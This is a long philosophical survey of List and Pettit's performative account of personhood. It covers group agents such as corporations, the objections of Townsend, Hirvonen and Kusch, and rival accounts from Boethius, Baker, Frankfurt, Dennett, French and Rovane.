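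Members also have to authorise a voice, which means treating what it says as settling what the group wants and believes. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought a single spokesperson could be that voice. Pettit finds this example misleading, because a group that obeys a dictator looks rather like one powerful individual with many helpers. Most groups have to construct a voice from several people's views. Hobbes thought majority voting could do this, but the discursive dilemma shows that its results sometimes need correcting. The last element is the capacity for commitment. Pettit says a group with the other four will inevitably have it, because the group can use the voice that settles its intentions to promise to stick to them.

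It is therefore much easier for a human group than for an animal to go from being an agent to being a person. A dog is an agent but will never be able to make a promise, whereas any chess club with a committee can promise to pay for the hall. Some readers will conclude that the standard for being a person is too low. Pettit could fairly reply that the club gets its language and grasp of obligations from members who are already persons, so it has much less to acquire than the dog would.

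### What *When Minds Converse* adds

That reply raises the question of how the members became persons. *When minds converse* (Pettit, 2025) argues that human minds are special because we can speak, and not the other way round. According to Princeton University's *Philip Pettit*, the book is the background text of his 2019 Oxford lectures. In *Minds that Speak*, Pettit (2019) describes his method. He imagines creatures otherwise like us who acquire a simple language for sharing information, and works out what would follow.

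In *Philip Pettit, When Minds Converse*, O'Madagain (2026) illustrates the argument with two hunters. One says the deer are in the valley, and the other says they are on the mountain. They can't hunt together until they settle the matter, so each comes under pressure to produce evidence. Over time, speakers learn to check their evidence before making a claim, and Pettit calls this checking judgement. Pettit gives similar accounts of five other capacities, including holding values, holding one another responsible and engaging with one another as persons.

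*Lecture 5. Minds that speak constitute persons and selves* keeps much the same idea of a person as *Group Agency*, as a speaker who can make and honour commitments. But Pettit concludes that persons can exist only in the company of other persons, a point *Group Agency* did not emphasize. This rests on a supposition he takes from Hobbes, that nobody can strictly commit to themselves, because anyone who can bind themselves can also release themselves. A castaway who promises herself a daily swim can let herself off whenever she likes.

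The sixth lecture also helps answer Pauer-Studer's complaint that List and Pettit never connect the mechanics of desire with standards of right and wrong. Suppose Lena tells Omar that she wants to give up smoking for the sake of her health, and invites him to count on it. That evening she craves a cigarette and smokes one. Neither her reasons nor her mind has changed, so by her own account she has failed. The desire she avowed is now a standard for the desires she feels, roughly as a judgement that something is desirable would be. So far, this explains only how Lena can fall short of her own standards. To explain moral standards, Pettit adds that speakers who depend on one another will come to share norms such as truthfulness and non-violence, and will silently pledge to keep them.

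The psychological evidence for the book is mixed. O'Madagain and colleagues gave three- and five-year-olds two conflicting clues about where a marble was. The three-year-olds tended to follow the latest clue without checking further. They were much more likely to look again when a partner who had seen different evidence chose the other hiding place, as Pettit's account would suggest. Great apes, by contrast, checked when their own evidence conflicted and largely ignored a partner who disagreed. O'Madagain concludes that capacities like judgement may arise in several ways, only some of which involve conversation. This weakens the claim that judgement needs speech, but it hardly affects the account of persons, since the experiment did not test whether apes can make promises.

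### Is one's own mind a thing to manage?

Townsend objects that Pettit describes people as if they were supervisors of their own minds. According to Pettit, a person makes up their mind about a proposition by getting clear about what it means, gathering the data and letting the data determine whether they assent. If all goes well, a belief results. Townsend says that such a thinker starts a process and then just waits to see what it produces.

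People are sometimes in that position. A gambler may know that a run of red does not make black more likely, yet still feel certain that black is due. She may have to stay away from casinos or ask her friends to keep her from gambling. But Townsend thinks she needs these techniques because she has failed to make up her mind. Normally, concluding that something is true and believing it are the same act.

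Townsend takes this alternative from the philosopher Richard Moran, who holds that people author their beliefs and intentions rather than manage them. They cannot believe whatever they like, since they have to answer to reasons. But once Lena has decided that she should help Omar, she doesn't need to find a way to produce the intention in herself.

The objection seems right about how making up one's mind feels from the inside, but it weakens the account of persons only slightly. Pettit agrees that people ordinarily answer questions about their beliefs by thinking about the world. He differs mainly in allowing a small gap between judging and believing, and the gambler's case shows that this gap is real. Omar needs to know whether he can rely on Lena, and it makes little difference to him whether she authors her intentions or manages them very well.

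Whether personhood requires authorship matters more for groups. Townsend points out that the managerial picture suits organisations, whose members can only influence the group's views from outside. If personhood requires authorship, a board that combines votes may not qualify, but a couple might. In Townsend's example, two parents work out together how much screen time their child should have. They agree on what evidence matters, consider it together and reach a conclusion that is theirs from the start, rather than combining two finished opinions.

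The contrast between the parents and the board is less sharp than Townsend suggests. When the water company's directors ordered a second test of the well, they were investigating the well, not just adjusting the company's opinions. Townsend also concedes that it is unclear how much agreement shared deliberation requires, or how such deliberation would avoid the discursive dilemma. So the objection is a reason to prefer boards that deliberate to boards that only count votes, but not yet a reason to deny that boards can be persons.

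### Answering for what one says

Townsend's other objection is that Pettit makes speakers responsible for the wrong thing. Suppose Per tells you that Oslo is south of Bergen. You may ask him how he knows, and he owes you reasons for thinking that it is true. In Pettit's terms, however, Per has avowed a belief, and the only excuse he has given up is that he was wrong about having it. Pettit thus makes Per responsible for living up to the picture he has given of his own mind, rather than for having reasons to think his claim about Oslo is true.

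The Air Canada case shows why this objection is more serious. Moffatt complained that the information about refunds was false, not that the airline had misdescribed its own beliefs. The case also counts against Townsend's suggestion that corporations may speak mainly to portray themselves, although Townsend accepts that groups can commit themselves to claims about the world.

Promises cause Pettit less trouble than assertions. In the fourth lecture, he says that a speaker who pledges to do something thereby pledges the intention to do it, so Lena owes Omar help and not just a steady intention. For assertions, he could draw on the story of the hunters, since a speaker who has learned to expect the question "How do you know?" is already answerable for the truth of what she says. Townsend was criticising Pettit's earlier work, but the table of excuses still needs a column for "I got the facts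 wrong". That excuse applies to plain statements about Oslo or refunds, not to reports or avowals about oneself, and the speaker can use it only if she took reasonable care. With that addition, the account of persons can stay largely as it is.

### Who makes the group?

Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how group agents begin. Pettit says that group agents are made, not born, and that a collection of people makes itself into one by starting to reason as a unit. But if only an agent can reason, the group must apparently be an agent before it can become one.

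Townsend imagines a television station that asks three viewers whether to replace one of two programmes, *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*, with Olympic diving. A majority wants the diving, a majority wants to keep *Game of Thrones*, and a majority wants to keep *Mad Men*. The results conflict, but nobody has been irrational, because the viewers are three strangers who disagree. A court whose majorities conflict in the same way seems to have a real problem, but perhaps only because we already think of the court as a single agent.

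Pettit can explain the difference without assuming that, because the judges share a purpose and the viewers don't. Each judge intends that they decide cases together, intends to do a share of the work, does so because the others seem to have the same intentions, and knows that all this is common knowledge. These are attitudes of individuals, and they give each judge a reason to mind if the court contradicts itself. Townsend accepts the explanation up to this point.

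Townsend argues that members who respond to the pressure cannot jointly intend to create a group that reasons, because each would have to stop acting as an independent agent and become part of the group's machinery. We cannot intend some of the things that involve us. For example, a man may wish to discover by pure accident that his partner is having an affair, but he can't intend to, since a discovery he tried to make would not be an accident.

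The comparison is not very convincing, because trying to set up a committee doesn't defeat itself the way trying to make an accidental discovery does. People join orchestras intending to follow the conductor, and they remain agents when they do. Pettit's later remarks on acquiescence support this answer, because he distinguishes employees, who know what they are doing and can answer for it, from ants. The founders of a company can also hold their first votes as individuals who want a workable plan. Their reasoning may only gradually become the company's reasoning, as the procedure settles and people begin to rely on it.

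Townsend tries to solve the puzzle by appealing to those other people. Nobody becomes a good chess player just by deciding to be one, since good players also have to accept them as one of their own. Similarly, a group might become an agent partly because a wider community recognises it as one. Pettit need not accept this, since the founders' procedures are enough to solve the puzzle. But he already holds that persons exist only among other persons, so he has to explain whether other people make someone a person or only recognise that they are one.

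## How this differs from intrinsic accounts

Whether other people make someone a person or only recognise that they are one depends on what sort of property being a person is. List and Pettit divide the possible answers into two conceptions. On the performative conception, "the mark of personhood is the ability to play a certain role" (*Group Agency*, p. 171, quoted in Smith 2018, *The Curious Case of Ronald McDonald’s Claim to Rights*). On the intrinsicist conception, persons differ from other things in what they are in themselves. The dispute between these conceptions combines three disagreements, and someone can agree with List and Pettit about one of them and not about the others.

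### Material, relations and treatment

The mousetrap and the diamond illustrated a disagreement about whether a person must be made of something in particular, such as living tissue or an immaterial soul. Some people think so, while others think anything with the right abilities would be a person, whatever it is made of.

A separate disagreement is about whether an entity could be a person regardless of what else exists. Philosophers call a property intrinsic, in the strict sense, if a thing has it whatever its surroundings are like. A key's mass is roughly intrinsic in this sense. Its ability to open a certain front door isn't, because changing the lock removes that ability without changing the key. That ability is functional, but other functional properties may not depend on surroundings, so List and Pettit can't show that personhood isn't intrinsic just by showing that it is functional.

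People also disagree about whether personhood depends on what an agent can do or on how others treat it. Either can be present without the other, just as some people can drive but have no licence and some licence holders can't drive. An agent might be able to keep promises even though nobody accepts any from it, or be officially recognised as a person even though it can't do anything. Having an ability also differs from using it, since a good driver isn't always driving.

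### The case for an inner nature

List and Pettit's examples of intrinsicism are mostly views on which persons have souls or something similar. The philosopher Onni Hirvonen complains that few philosophers now defend such views, and that List and Pettit never argue against more credible ones.

The classic intrinsicist definition comes from Boethius, a Roman philosopher of the early sixth century, who defined a person as an individual substance of a rational nature. The church taught that Christ was one person with both a human and a divine nature, so Boethius needed a definition that distinguished a person from a nature. A substance here is something that exists in its own right, as a horse does but its colour doesn't. A horse isn't a person, though, because it isn't rational. A follower of Boethius would probably exclude a company too, because it consists of substances but isn't one itself.

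The word "nature" gives this definition an advantage. A man whose fever has left him unable to reason still has a rational nature, so he is still a person. An account based on what people actually do needs further argument to reach that result.

In his fifth lecture, Pettit classes Boethius with philosophers who define persons by general abilities such as reasoning. Others define them by their duties, by their rights, or by an ideal they try to live up to. Pettit claims his own account explains why all these definitions are attractive. Someone who makes commitments has to be able to reason. She takes on a duty to do something when she gives up an excuse for not doing it. She must have some rights, because she can commit herself only where she is free to choose. Being a person also comes with the ideal of keeping one's commitments.

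This point counts in Pettit's favour, but it depends on treating a rational nature as a set of abilities. A follower of Boethius would say that the abilities come from the nature, and that the feverish man has lost the use of them but still has the nature.

Hirvonen mentions two modern alternatives. One is animalism, the view that each of us is a human organism, which Eric Olson discusses in *What Are We?* (2007). The main argument for it begins with the human animal sitting in your chair, which has your brain and so presumably thinks your thoughts. If you were something other than the animal, there would be two thinkers in the chair, and you couldn't tell which one you were. It is simpler to suppose that you are the animal. If so, you began as an embryo that couldn't think, and you could survive in a coma without any mental life.

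Animalism is a claim about what we are, and it leaves open what makes something a person, so it need not contradict List and Pettit. An animalist can say that "person" describes a condition that animals enter and leave, much as "student" does, and that a robot could be a person without being an animal. List and Pettit could agree that Lena is an organism that can now make promises, and that an airline is an organisation that can make them. Hirvonen is right that they don't reply to animalism, but they may not need to.

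In the refund case, the company concluded that it owed the customer a refund when two of its three managers thought it didn't, so its views were not just a copy of theirs. This gives an answer to animalists who might still worry that a company is an unnecessary thinker in addition to the people in its boardroom.

The constitution view, which Lynne Rudder Baker defends in *Persons and Bodies* (2000), is a more direct rival. Baker holds that a body constitutes a person without being the same thing as the person, much as a lump of bronze constitutes a statue. Melting the statue down would destroy it but not the bronze. For Baker, a first-person perspective makes something a person. In its full form, this is the ability to think of oneself as oneself. People use this ability when they wonder how they will die, which a dog can't do even though it can want to get out of the rain.

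On Baker's view, a person could in principle exchange a human body for an artificial one, provided that the first-person perspective continued. She therefore agrees with List and Pettit that being a person depends on what something can do rather than what it is made of, but she disagrees with them about which ability matters. For Baker, a company that kept every promise would still not be a person if it had no perspective of its own.

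Pettit could reply by drawing on the fifth lecture, where he distinguishes being an agent from having a self. The table-tidying robot must register that a bottle is near, meaning near to itself, but it never has to pick itself out from among other things. A person has to do this to make a promise. Lena can't promise to help Omar unless she understands that she herself must get up on Saturday. Pettit could accept Baker's requirement and explain it as something that promising involves. A company can meet the requirement in a functional sense, since an airline's board knows that its own airline owes the refund, not a competitor. If a first-person perspective also requires experience, the company presumably fails, and Baker and Pettit would have to argue about why experience should matter for owing a refund.

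The intrinsicists' best argument, however, is that people can make promises because of what they are like. Their promises are evidence that they are persons, just as a fever is evidence of an infection, but nobody defines an infection as a fever. List makes a similar argument against Dennett, insisting that evidence of agency is not agency itself. It would be strange for him to accept this about agents and then hold that persons are whatever behaves like a person. The argument works against any account on which outward performance is enough. It has much less force against an account based on the ability behind the performance, since an ability can explain what an agent does.

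### Hobbes and Locke

List and Pettit place their view in an older tradition that includes Hobbes and Locke. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes counts a man as a person when his words and actions are "considered" to be his own or to stand for those of someone or something else. He is a natural person in the first case and an artificial one in the second. Hobbes notes that the Latin *persona* meant an actor's disguise or mask, and that to "personate" someone is to speak or act for them. A lawyer personates a client in court, and Lena personates herself in ordinary conversation. Pettit takes from this the idea that persons speak for themselves, in words that they author and own, and invite others to rely on them.

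Hobbes's word "considered" suggests instead that being a person depends on how others take one's words. In *Of Man*, the part of *Leviathan* that contains the definition, he says that a rector, master or overseer may personate a church, a hospital or a bridge. A bridge cannot authorise anybody, so the authority has to come from its owners or governors, which Hobbes thinks is possible only under a civil government. Read literally, his definition makes the overseer who speaks for the bridge the artificial person. Counting the bridge itself as a person would be a large departure from Pettit's account, in which persons must be able to keep their word.

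Locke called "person" a forensic term, one used in judging who did what and who deserves credit or blame for it. He distinguished the person from the human being, which stays the same as long as its life continues. In his example, a prince's consciousness enters a cobbler's body. Locke says the result is the same person as the prince, accountable only for what the prince did. This helps List and Pettit because it ties being a person to answering for actions rather than to having a particular body.

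Locke's sentence about the forensic term, as the history site Brewminate quotes it, limits the term to intelligent agents "capable of a Law, and Happiness and Misery". The last part suits List and Pettit less well, because an airline may be capable of a law, but it is hard to see how it could feel misery. Earlier in the same chapter, Locke also describes a person as a thinking being that has reason and can consider itself as itself, which is close to Baker's view. Both sides can therefore cite Locke, though List and Pettit's persons need to meet only part of his definition.

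### Kusch on the history and the word

*The Metaphysics and Politics of Corporate Personhood* (Kusch 2014) argues that the division between intrinsicist and performative conceptions doesn't fit the historical record. List and Pettit treat Pope Innocent IV and Thomas Aquinas as early supporters of group persons, but according to Kusch, both thought groups were only fictional agents. Pettit's reading of *personae fictae* as artificial but real persons is a partial reply. However, he attributes that reading to the lawyers who came after Innocent, so it doesn't show that Innocent himself held this view.

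More seriously, List and Pettit's division leaves out the question of whether groups are real agents, which is what lawyers mostly argued about. Banaś (2025), in *Ontology of Legal Personhood*, divides the historical theories of the corporation into three. On the aggregate theory, a corporation is just its members under a collective name. On the concession theory, it exists because the state allows it to. On the realist theory, it exists in its own right. The German jurist Otto von Gierke was a realist who compared organised groups to living organisms with wills of their own. He agreed with List and Pettit that companies can be persons, but he was in effect an intrinsicist, because he accepted group persons for what he thought they were in themselves.

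Kusch says in a note that he is targeting their combination of realism about groups with a performative account of persons. He doesn't mind their choosing the parts of history they like, but he objects that they justify their choices too little and that these choices make it hard to see what people were fighting about. Here he follows the philosopher John Dewey, who asked what political purposes each theory of the corporation had served. In *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926), Dewey concluded that in law "person" means roughly whatever the law makes it mean, and that people had used the same theory for opposite ends.

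None of this shows that the performative account is false. List and Pettit could drop Innocent and Aquinas and keep their definition of a person unchanged. But they could then no longer suggest that they are describing an idea people have long shared, and would have to defend the definition on its merits.

Kusch's other objection makes that harder. He argues that "person", at least when people apply it to groups, is an essentially contested concept. W. B. Gallie introduced this term in 1956 for concepts like art and democracy. Even well-informed people keep disagreeing about how to use such concepts, partly because they care about different aspects of them. Two people may know all the same facts about an airline, but one is more impressed that it makes contracts and usually keeps them, while the other is more impressed that it can't suffer and that investors can buy and sell it. List and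 Pettit count the airline as a person because of its similarities to human persons, and use the differences only to limit its rights. Kusch asks why the differences shouldn't show instead that the airline isn't a person.

Kusch says that List and Pettit think only their way of weighing the facts keeps corporations from escaping responsibility. This isn't a good enough reason, because someone could accept that the ferry company met List and Pettit's conditions for responsibility, and therefore blame it for the sinking, without calling it a person.

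They have a better reason in the practice of mutual obligation. We need a word for whatever can make a promise, accept an apology or complain about a broken contract. "Human being" and "agent" are both too broad, since newborns are human beings and dogs are agents, but neither can do these things. This is a reason to use "person" in this way, but it doesn't show that the word has always meant this. Kusch concedes that he has no worked-out alternative and says, fairly, that a critic doesn't need one.

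### Is the theory partly intrinsic?

Hirvonen thinks the performative account already contains intrinsic elements. On page 177, List and Pettit say that performing as a person takes reasoning, rationality and various abilities to regulate oneself. An agent has these abilities in itself, largely independent of other people's attitudes. But the agent also has to belong to a system of obligations, which is a social condition, so Hirvonen concludes that the theory is mixed. Townsend similarly notes that Pettit doesn't explicitly separate the performances that qualify something as a person from the inner workings that make those performances possible.

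Hirvonen is right if "intrinsic" is used in its strict sense. Lena's ability to check her beliefs for consistency belongs to her, whatever anyone thinks of her. But List and Pettit can admit this without changing much of their view. They still deny that a person needs a soul, a human body or any other particular make-up. They can't describe their opponents as people who think an agent's intrinsic features matter, though, because List and Pettit think so too.

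Hirvonen's own proposal develops Hegel's idea that persons become and remain persons by recognising one another. It uses the contemporary philosopher Axel Honneth's division of recognition into love, respect and esteem. Suppose Lena's brother comforts her when she is ill, Omar treats her promise as binding, and her orchestra admires her playing. In loving her, her brother responds to her needs and feelings, which helps to give her basic confidence in herself. In respecting her, Omar responds to her ability to reason and make moral decisions, which supports her self-respect. In esteeming her, the orchestra responds to what is distinctive about her, which supports her self-esteem. Hirvonen also adopts Heikki Ikäheimo's analysis, on which Lena is recognised only if she regards the others as competent to judge her, so admiration from someone whose opinion she thinks worthless doesn't count.

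On this view, List and Pettit have described only respect. Companies can receive respect because they can commit themselves to moral standards. They can also receive esteem because they have reputations and can adjust their view of themselves in response. Love is more difficult because a company has no body to comfort, no childhood in which someone's care made it feel secure, and apparently no feelings apart from those of its members. Hirvonen allows that people can care about a group's aims for their own sake, as a human rights worker might value a minority's goals simply because that group has them, but this is weaker than love in Honneth's sense. Hirvonen concludes that groups are persons in some dimensions and not in others.

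This explains quite well why it seems both natural and slightly absurd to call an airline a person. It is less convincing as an account of what a person is. A hermit whom nobody loves or admires can still owe someone money. Hirvonen also regards legal personhood as an institutional form of moral respect, on the grounds that we wouldn't hold something legally responsible if it weren't morally responsible. But New Zealand's law gives the Whanganui River liabilities, although nobody thinks the river is morally responsible for what it does. Hirvonen does accept that some legal systems separate legal and moral personhood, and the river is an extreme example.

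### A castaway, a sleeper, a slave and a bridge

Most adults count as persons whether the criterion is ability, performance or recognition, but the three criteria give different results in less ordinary cases. In this table, recognition means that others actually treat the entity as a person.

| | Ability | Performance | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castaway | yes, at least at first | no | no |
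| Sleeper | yes | no | yes |
| Slave denied all standing | yes | hardly any | no |
| Bridge with an overseer | no | no | yes |

Pettit claims that persons can exist only in one another's company. Taken literally, this has the awkward implication that the only survivor of a shipwreck stops being a person once everyone else has died. Smith doesn't think the performative account has to go that far, because someone in isolation may still be capable of performing as a person.

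Pettit calls the capacity to speak for oneself "exercise-dependent". This could mean that people have the capacity only while they are using it, or that they acquire and maintain it by using it, as they do with a language. The comparison with language makes the second interpretation more plausible. Nobody learns French alone, but a French sailor stranded on an island still knows it, although she might forget a good deal after thirty years. She also still owes her sister any money she borrowed before the shipwreck, and she can make a promise to the first rescuer who lands. Pettit's *When Minds Converse* supports this interpretation, since it describes skills that people first acquire in conversation and then internalise. Other people are therefore necessary for becoming a person and for doing most of what persons do. It doesn't follow that they have to be there all the time, because someone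 can keep the capacity to deal with others even when there are no others left.

Sleep is a problem for any account that makes performance essential to being a person. Lena can't answer for anything while she is asleep, but it would be ridiculous to say that she stops being a person every night. An account based on promises has a particular reason to avoid this conclusion. If she promised on Thursday to help on Saturday, the promise has to bind her while she sleeps on Friday night, or promises would be nearly useless.

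Hobbes says that a guardian may act for people who lose the use of reason for longer. They do not count as authors of what they do in the meantime unless they judge it reasonable when they recover. He therefore treats them differently from the bridge, which will never be able to judge anything. This fits the ability criterion only if the criterion covers abilities that someone can't use at the moment. How far it extends to people who have not yet developed the abilities, or never will, is a question about their rights as much as about the word "person".

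A company whose directors have all resigned falls between the sleeper and the bridge. It still has debts, but it can't answer for them and won't regain that ability by itself. If its shareholders know how to appoint a new board and are willing to, the company seems more like the sleeper. If they have all died or lost interest, it is more like the bridge.

The most important case is a slave whose owner and neighbours accept no promises from him and never answer his complaints. If being a person consists in being recognised by others, their refusal to recognise him means that he is not a person, and so their excuse for ignoring him, that he isn't a person, is correct. Any account with this result is badly wrong. The performance criterion does little better if performing "effectively" requires that others respond.

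Smith comes close to the same difficulty. She argues that someone without the opportunity to enter freely into promises can't count as a person on the performative account, and infers that persons have a right to that opportunity. But if lacking the opportunity means that a slave isn't a person, he has no right to it as a person, even though he is the one who needs it. Her argument works better if he is a person because of what he could do, since he can then complain that others are stopping him from doing it.

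Actual slave societies were usually less consistent than this imaginary one. The 54th *Federalist* paper (1788), usually attributed to James Madison, points out that American law treated slaves as property when their owners sold them but as moral persons when it punished them for violence. The law relied on their ability to answer for their actions but denied them most of the claims that go with that ability. An owner might also admire a slave's skill, which is a sort of esteem, as Kusch notes in passing while discussing respect.

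Hirvonen can reply that recognition is supposed to respond to what a being is like. The being has to meet, or at least have the potential to meet, certain general criteria, such as a capacity for rational thought, so the slave's owner is failing to recognise someone who deserves recognition. This is right about the slave, but it means his capacities determine what he deserves before anyone recognises him. Recognition is still important because of its effects. People who never receive any may lose confidence in their own judgement, and children to whom nobody speaks don't learn to make promises.

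Treating the bridge as a person isn't enough to make it one. The overseer can demand money for repairs in the bridge's name, and a court can order him to pay somebody out of its funds. Like the Whanganui River, the bridge then has rights and duties but none of the functions of a person. If the overseer promises to reopen the bridge by Easter, he has to remember the promise because the bridge can't.

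### The reading that survives

List and Pettit can be read in more than one way. Hirvonen takes them to mean that an agent is a person only if others actually respect it and hold it responsible, and that being fit to be held responsible is not enough. Their remarks about unfamiliar agents suggest otherwise. On page 174, in a passage Smith quotes, they imagine a Martian, a robot or a specially trained chimpanzee, and say that if it "proves capable of engaging us" on the basis of shared obligations, we have every reason to include it in the community of persons. The reason for including it is an ability it already has, and would have even if nobody included it.

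The ability reading is also the only one that gives acceptable answers in all four cases. On this reading, a person is an agent that has the abilities needed to owe things to others and to make and answer claims, even when it isn't using them or no one acknowledges them. The abilities can exist in any material that supports them. They are abilities to deal with other people, and human beings develop them among other people, but a person can keep them when alone.

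Groups also depend on recognition by their own members. A chess club can promise to pay for a hall only because its members treat the committee's decisions as the club's. If they stop doing so, the club can no longer promise anything. But if the hall's owner refuses to deal with chess clubs, the club loses only an opportunity and can try another hall.

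## Other accounts that rest personhood on agency

Before List and Pettit, other philosophers had argued since the 1970s that being a person depends on what an agent can do. They require different abilities, so they disagree about which agents are persons.

### Three addicts

P. F. Strawson defined a person as the type of thing to which one can ascribe both states of consciousness and bodily characteristics. Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), objected that many animals fit this definition. He wanted a definition that captured what people find most important and most troubling about themselves. He allowed that members of other species could in principle be persons, and that some human beings might not be.

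Frankfurt defines a person as someone who has second-order volitions, which means wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A dog can want the sausage on the counter, but a person can also want to have, or not to have, a certain desire. Frankfurt calls this a second-order desire, and it isn't always a volition. He imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug.

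Frankfurt illustrates this with two addicts who have the same craving and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may also have conflicting desires and may plan cleverly how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. When the unwilling addict takes the drug, he has lost a struggle and can say that a force other than his own moved him. The wanton can't lose such a struggle because he doesn't side with either desire. Frankfurt thinks that small children and all non-human animals with desires are wantons.

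Frankfurt's main argument for this condition is that it explains free will. He proposes that having a free will means being able to have the will you want. Only someone with second-order volitions can enjoy this freedom or miss it, which explains why people don't attribute free will to a dog that can run wherever it likes. But Frankfurt doesn't think moral responsibility requires a free will. He describes a third addict who is delighted to be addicted and would take steps to revive the craving if it faded. The craving would move this addict whether or not he wanted it to, so his will isn't free, but he takes the drug willingly and may be responsible for doing so.

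A second-order desire is only another desire, and someone could have a third-order desire to be rid of it, so it is unclear why it should have this authority. Frankfurt answers that a person can end the series by committing himself decisively to one desire, after which no further question arises. This stops the regress, but a man whose parents drilled him into hating idleness might make such a commitment without much thought.

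Second-order volitions also don't have to be moral, and Frankfurt accepts that people can form them capriciously. They don't have to be expressed to anyone either. In Pettit's example, Lena told Omar that she wanted to give up smoking and then smoked that evening. Frankfurt would say much the same about her as about the unwilling addict, but telling Omar makes no difference on his account. A castaway who had never met anyone could be a person in Frankfurt's sense by hating her own laziness, even if she didn't know what a promise was.

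### A dog that wanted the chair

Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), fits Frankfurt's idea into a longer list. He discusses six conditions:

1. A person is rational.
2. Others can ascribe beliefs, desires and similar states to it.
3. Others take a certain stance towards it.
4. It can reciprocate by taking that stance towards them.
5. It can communicate in words.
6. It is conscious in a special way, which Dennett connects with self-consciousness.

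Dennett's intentional stance means treating something as a rational holder of beliefs and desires, so the conditions of rationality, mental states and the stance are met together. A potted ivy that grows round a corner towards the light meets all three, though only just. Each of the remaining conditions depends on those before it.

Reciprocity requires beliefs or desires about the beliefs and desires of others. Dennett reports a story from Peter Ashley, whose dog liked to sleep in his chair. One evening, after whimpering failed to get him out of it, she went to the front door and scratched at it. Ashley got up to let her out, and she ran back and took the chair. She seems to have wanted him to believe that she wanted to go out. But she may only have learned that scratching brings him to the door, in which case she needn't have had any thoughts about his beliefs. Dennett says the first explanation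 would be better supported if she had tried something new, such as running to the window and growling.

Language requires more than this. Dennett relies on the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed that a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends three things:

1. that her audience respond in a certain way, for instance by believing something
2. that the audience recognise this intention
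3. that the audience respond because they recognise it.

A father who leaves broken china lying around for his wife to see may intend her to find out that their daughter broke it. But he hasn't told her, since his plan would work even if she never realised he had one. To tell her, he would have to intend her to recognise his intention. Communicating in words therefore requires reciprocity, so Dennett concludes that reciprocity doesn't depend on language.

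Dennett draws on Elizabeth Anscombe's work on intention in his account of self-consciousness. He argues that people are responsible for an intentional action only if they were aware of what they were doing, because otherwise they couldn't give their reasons and nobody could argue them out of it. He also connects self-consciousness to Frankfurt's second-order volitions. To change their own desires, people have to ask themselves what those desires are and then persuade, threaten or bribe themselves, much as they would somebody else. Dennett's account anticipates Pettit's later view that people first acquire the skills of a person in conversation and then apply them to themselves.

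Dennett thinks that all six conditions are necessary, but he won't say that together they are sufficient. They describe an ideal that nobody fully meets, so any threshold for being a person would be arbitrary. He concludes that when someone knowingly and freely does wrong, the evidence for blaming them is also evidence that they fall short of the ideal, and so a reason to doubt that they are a person at all.

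Dennett's worry seems too pessimistic. One broken promise is weak evidence that somebody can't keep promises, just as one wrong note is weak evidence that a pianist can't play. The worry is more serious for someone like the van swindler, if other people's claims never have any effect on him.

### A company's own reasons

In his notes, Dennett mentions that the political philosopher John Rawls allowed firms, churches and teams to be parties to a social contract, but he sets these "compound" persons aside. Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that certain business corporations are intentional agents, meaning that they can do things on purpose. Axeman (1990), in *The Duo-Dimensionality of Corporate Responsibility*, explains how he gets from there to moral personhood. The argument runs roughly as follows:

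1. To be morally accountable for an event, a party must have intended it, or brought it about by doing something intentionally.
2. Any agent that can act intentionally is a moral person.
3. Some corporations can act intentionally, because they act for reasons of their own.
4. So these corporations are moral persons.

The third premise depends on what French calls the corporate internal decision structure. This consists of an organisation chart, which shows who has authority over what, and rules for recognising when a decision is the corporation's. Suppose an airline manager signs an order to close a route because her boss told her to. If the right people approved the closure, and it follows from a policy of dropping routes that lose money, her signature is also the airline's act of closing the route. The airline's reason is that the route was losing money. If she had closed it without approval,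 to spite a colleague in another city, the act would have been only hers. A crowd has no such structure, so French treats it as a mere collection of individuals.

Axeman describes three critics who deny that this structure produces real intentions. Thomas Donaldson argues that corporations don't originate intentions. Manuel Velasquez argues that an intentional act needs one agent who both forms the plan and carries it out with bodily movements, and a corporation has no body. John Ladd sees corporations as amoral because they can only choose means to their fixed goals. Axeman agrees that French is wrong, and concludes that a corporation has only legal responsibility, while the people who make its decisions have moral responsibility.

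Velasquez's requirement is hard to accept, because a gangster who has somebody killed may do nothing except nod, and the killing is still his doing. This example doesn't answer Donaldson, since the gangster has a mind to form the plan with. The refund case is a better answer to Donaldson, because most of the managers rejected the view that the company reached.

Ladd's objection damages French's account more than List and Pettit's. Ashley's dog presumably took the chair on purpose, but nobody would call the dog a moral person, so French's second premise is too broad. List and Pettit also require that an agent can judge its options in moral terms. If a firm could consider only profit, they could agree with Ladd that it wasn't fit to be held responsible. Whether all firms are like this depends on how people organise them.

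### One person in several bodies

Carol Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, argues that a set of thoughts belongs to a single agent because the thoughts form a deliberative point of view, which consists of everything the agent takes into account together when deciding what to do. She distinguishes this from the point of view of a conscious subject, who has experiences, and from the bodily point of view of an animal, which perceives and moves from a particular place. Human beings acquire the conscious and bodily points of view through normal development, but a deliberative point of view arises only when someone starts weighing considerations together.

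An agent of this kind is committed to rational unity, meaning that it aims to do what would be best given everything it thinks. It has to remove contradictions from its beliefs, rank the things it values, identify its options and work out what its thoughts together imply. Nobody manages this completely, but for Rovane the commitment is enough, because it gives others a standard for criticising the agent and gives the agent a reason to listen. Others can then converse, argue and exchange promises with it, which is Rovane's social test for being a person.

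This test doesn't require all the thoughts to be in one head. Rovane's example is her own philosophy department at Columbia, which had to redesign its doctoral programme. Some members wanted two foreign languages, some wanted a serious logic requirement, and Rovane wanted no standard requirements beyond the dissertation. If they had voted on each proposal separately, the results might not have made sense together. A vote on complete packages would have avoided that problem, but then the director of graduate studies could have told students only that a majority had chosen the package, for various reasons.

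Rovane recommends that the members of a group share all their considerations and work out together what these imply. If they decide, for instance, that a language requirement is pointless unless students become highly proficient, they should ask whether the same is true of logic. Robert Oppenheimer similarly insisted that the separate teams on the Manhattan Project share their results, and told people not to come to meetings to defend conclusions they had already reached. Rovane thinks that a group that deliberates this way is literally one agent, and can be a person.

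A single human being can also contain more than one agent. Rovane imagines a girl who lives in a traditional immigrant home in New York and goes to an elite public high school. She may deliberate from one set of considerations at home and from a quite different set at school. If so, Rovane says, there may be two agents. They may share many beliefs and desires, as many pairs of friends do, and still be two agents.

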